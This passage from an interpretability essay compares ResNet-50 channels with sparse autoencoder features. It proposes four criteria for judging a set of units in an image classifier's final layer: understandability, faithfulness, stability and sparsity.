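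Their explanation is that a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately can make the units special, and Godfrey and colleagues' rotation tests support this for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's final channels are in the same position as Llama's activations, so we have no reason to assume that an autoencoder would find a shorter description of the final layer than the channels give.

But a task can depend on only a few units without those units having clear meanings. For example, 200 polysemantic neurons could control the verb perfectly. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow task with two possible answers, while an ImageNet classifier has to separate 1,000 classes with a single readout. The closest result for images is Wong and colleagues' sparse readout, which needed only about 20 to 30 of ResNet-50's channels per class. Fitting the same kind of readout to autoencoder features would show whether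 it can reach the same accuracy with fewer features than channels. This comparison would be fairer than most because both sets of units would be used for the same task.

### What a good set of units should do

According to *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), people should be able to understand an explanation, test it in controlled experiments and use it to change the model's behaviour precisely. Zhang and Wang's criteria instead concern the whole set of units. Units and concepts should match one to one, the set should cover everything that matters without including units that never activate, and only a few units should be active for any input. For the final layer of an image classifier, four properties cover most of these requirements.

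People should understand the units well enough to predict moderate responses as well as strong ones. Their predictions should be more accurate than those for random directions in the same layer or for units fitted to an untrained network. The same test, with the same limit on description length, should apply to the channels, their split parts and the learned directions.

The units should also be faithful to the computation. Channels and exact splits, such as those of Hesse and colleagues, are faithful automatically, but autoencoders only approximate the computation. Accuracy is a lenient measure of their error, since a reconstruction can change many class scores without changing which is highest. Comparing the scores would be stricter, and in a final layer it takes only one matrix multiplication.

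A stable method should find the same units when it is fitted twice to the same network, which is trivially true of channels and mostly true of the best autoencoders. A harder test is whether the units match after the network itself is retrained. Channels do poorly on this test, matching only partly between networks. If learned directions matched better, that would be a strong argument for using them, because it would suggest that they depend more on the task and less on chance differences in training.

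Finally, explaining an image should take few units, because nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms. This often conflicts with faithfulness, because dropping small contributions shortens an explanation but leaves more of the score unexplained. DUNE reproduces the original activity exactly, but most of its units are at least slightly active on every input, and some take negative values.

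A set of units can meet all four criteria and still be useless. The 1,000 class scores have names, follow exactly from the network's computation, mean the same thing in every network trained on ImageNet, and usually only a few are high for a given image. But they don't explain how the network recognised a tractor. A useful set of units also has to be finer than the labels, with units for parts such as wheels and windows that many classes share. The four criteria don't determine how much finer. O'Mahony and colleagues had to make that choice when they set the threshold that separated scuba divers from coral.
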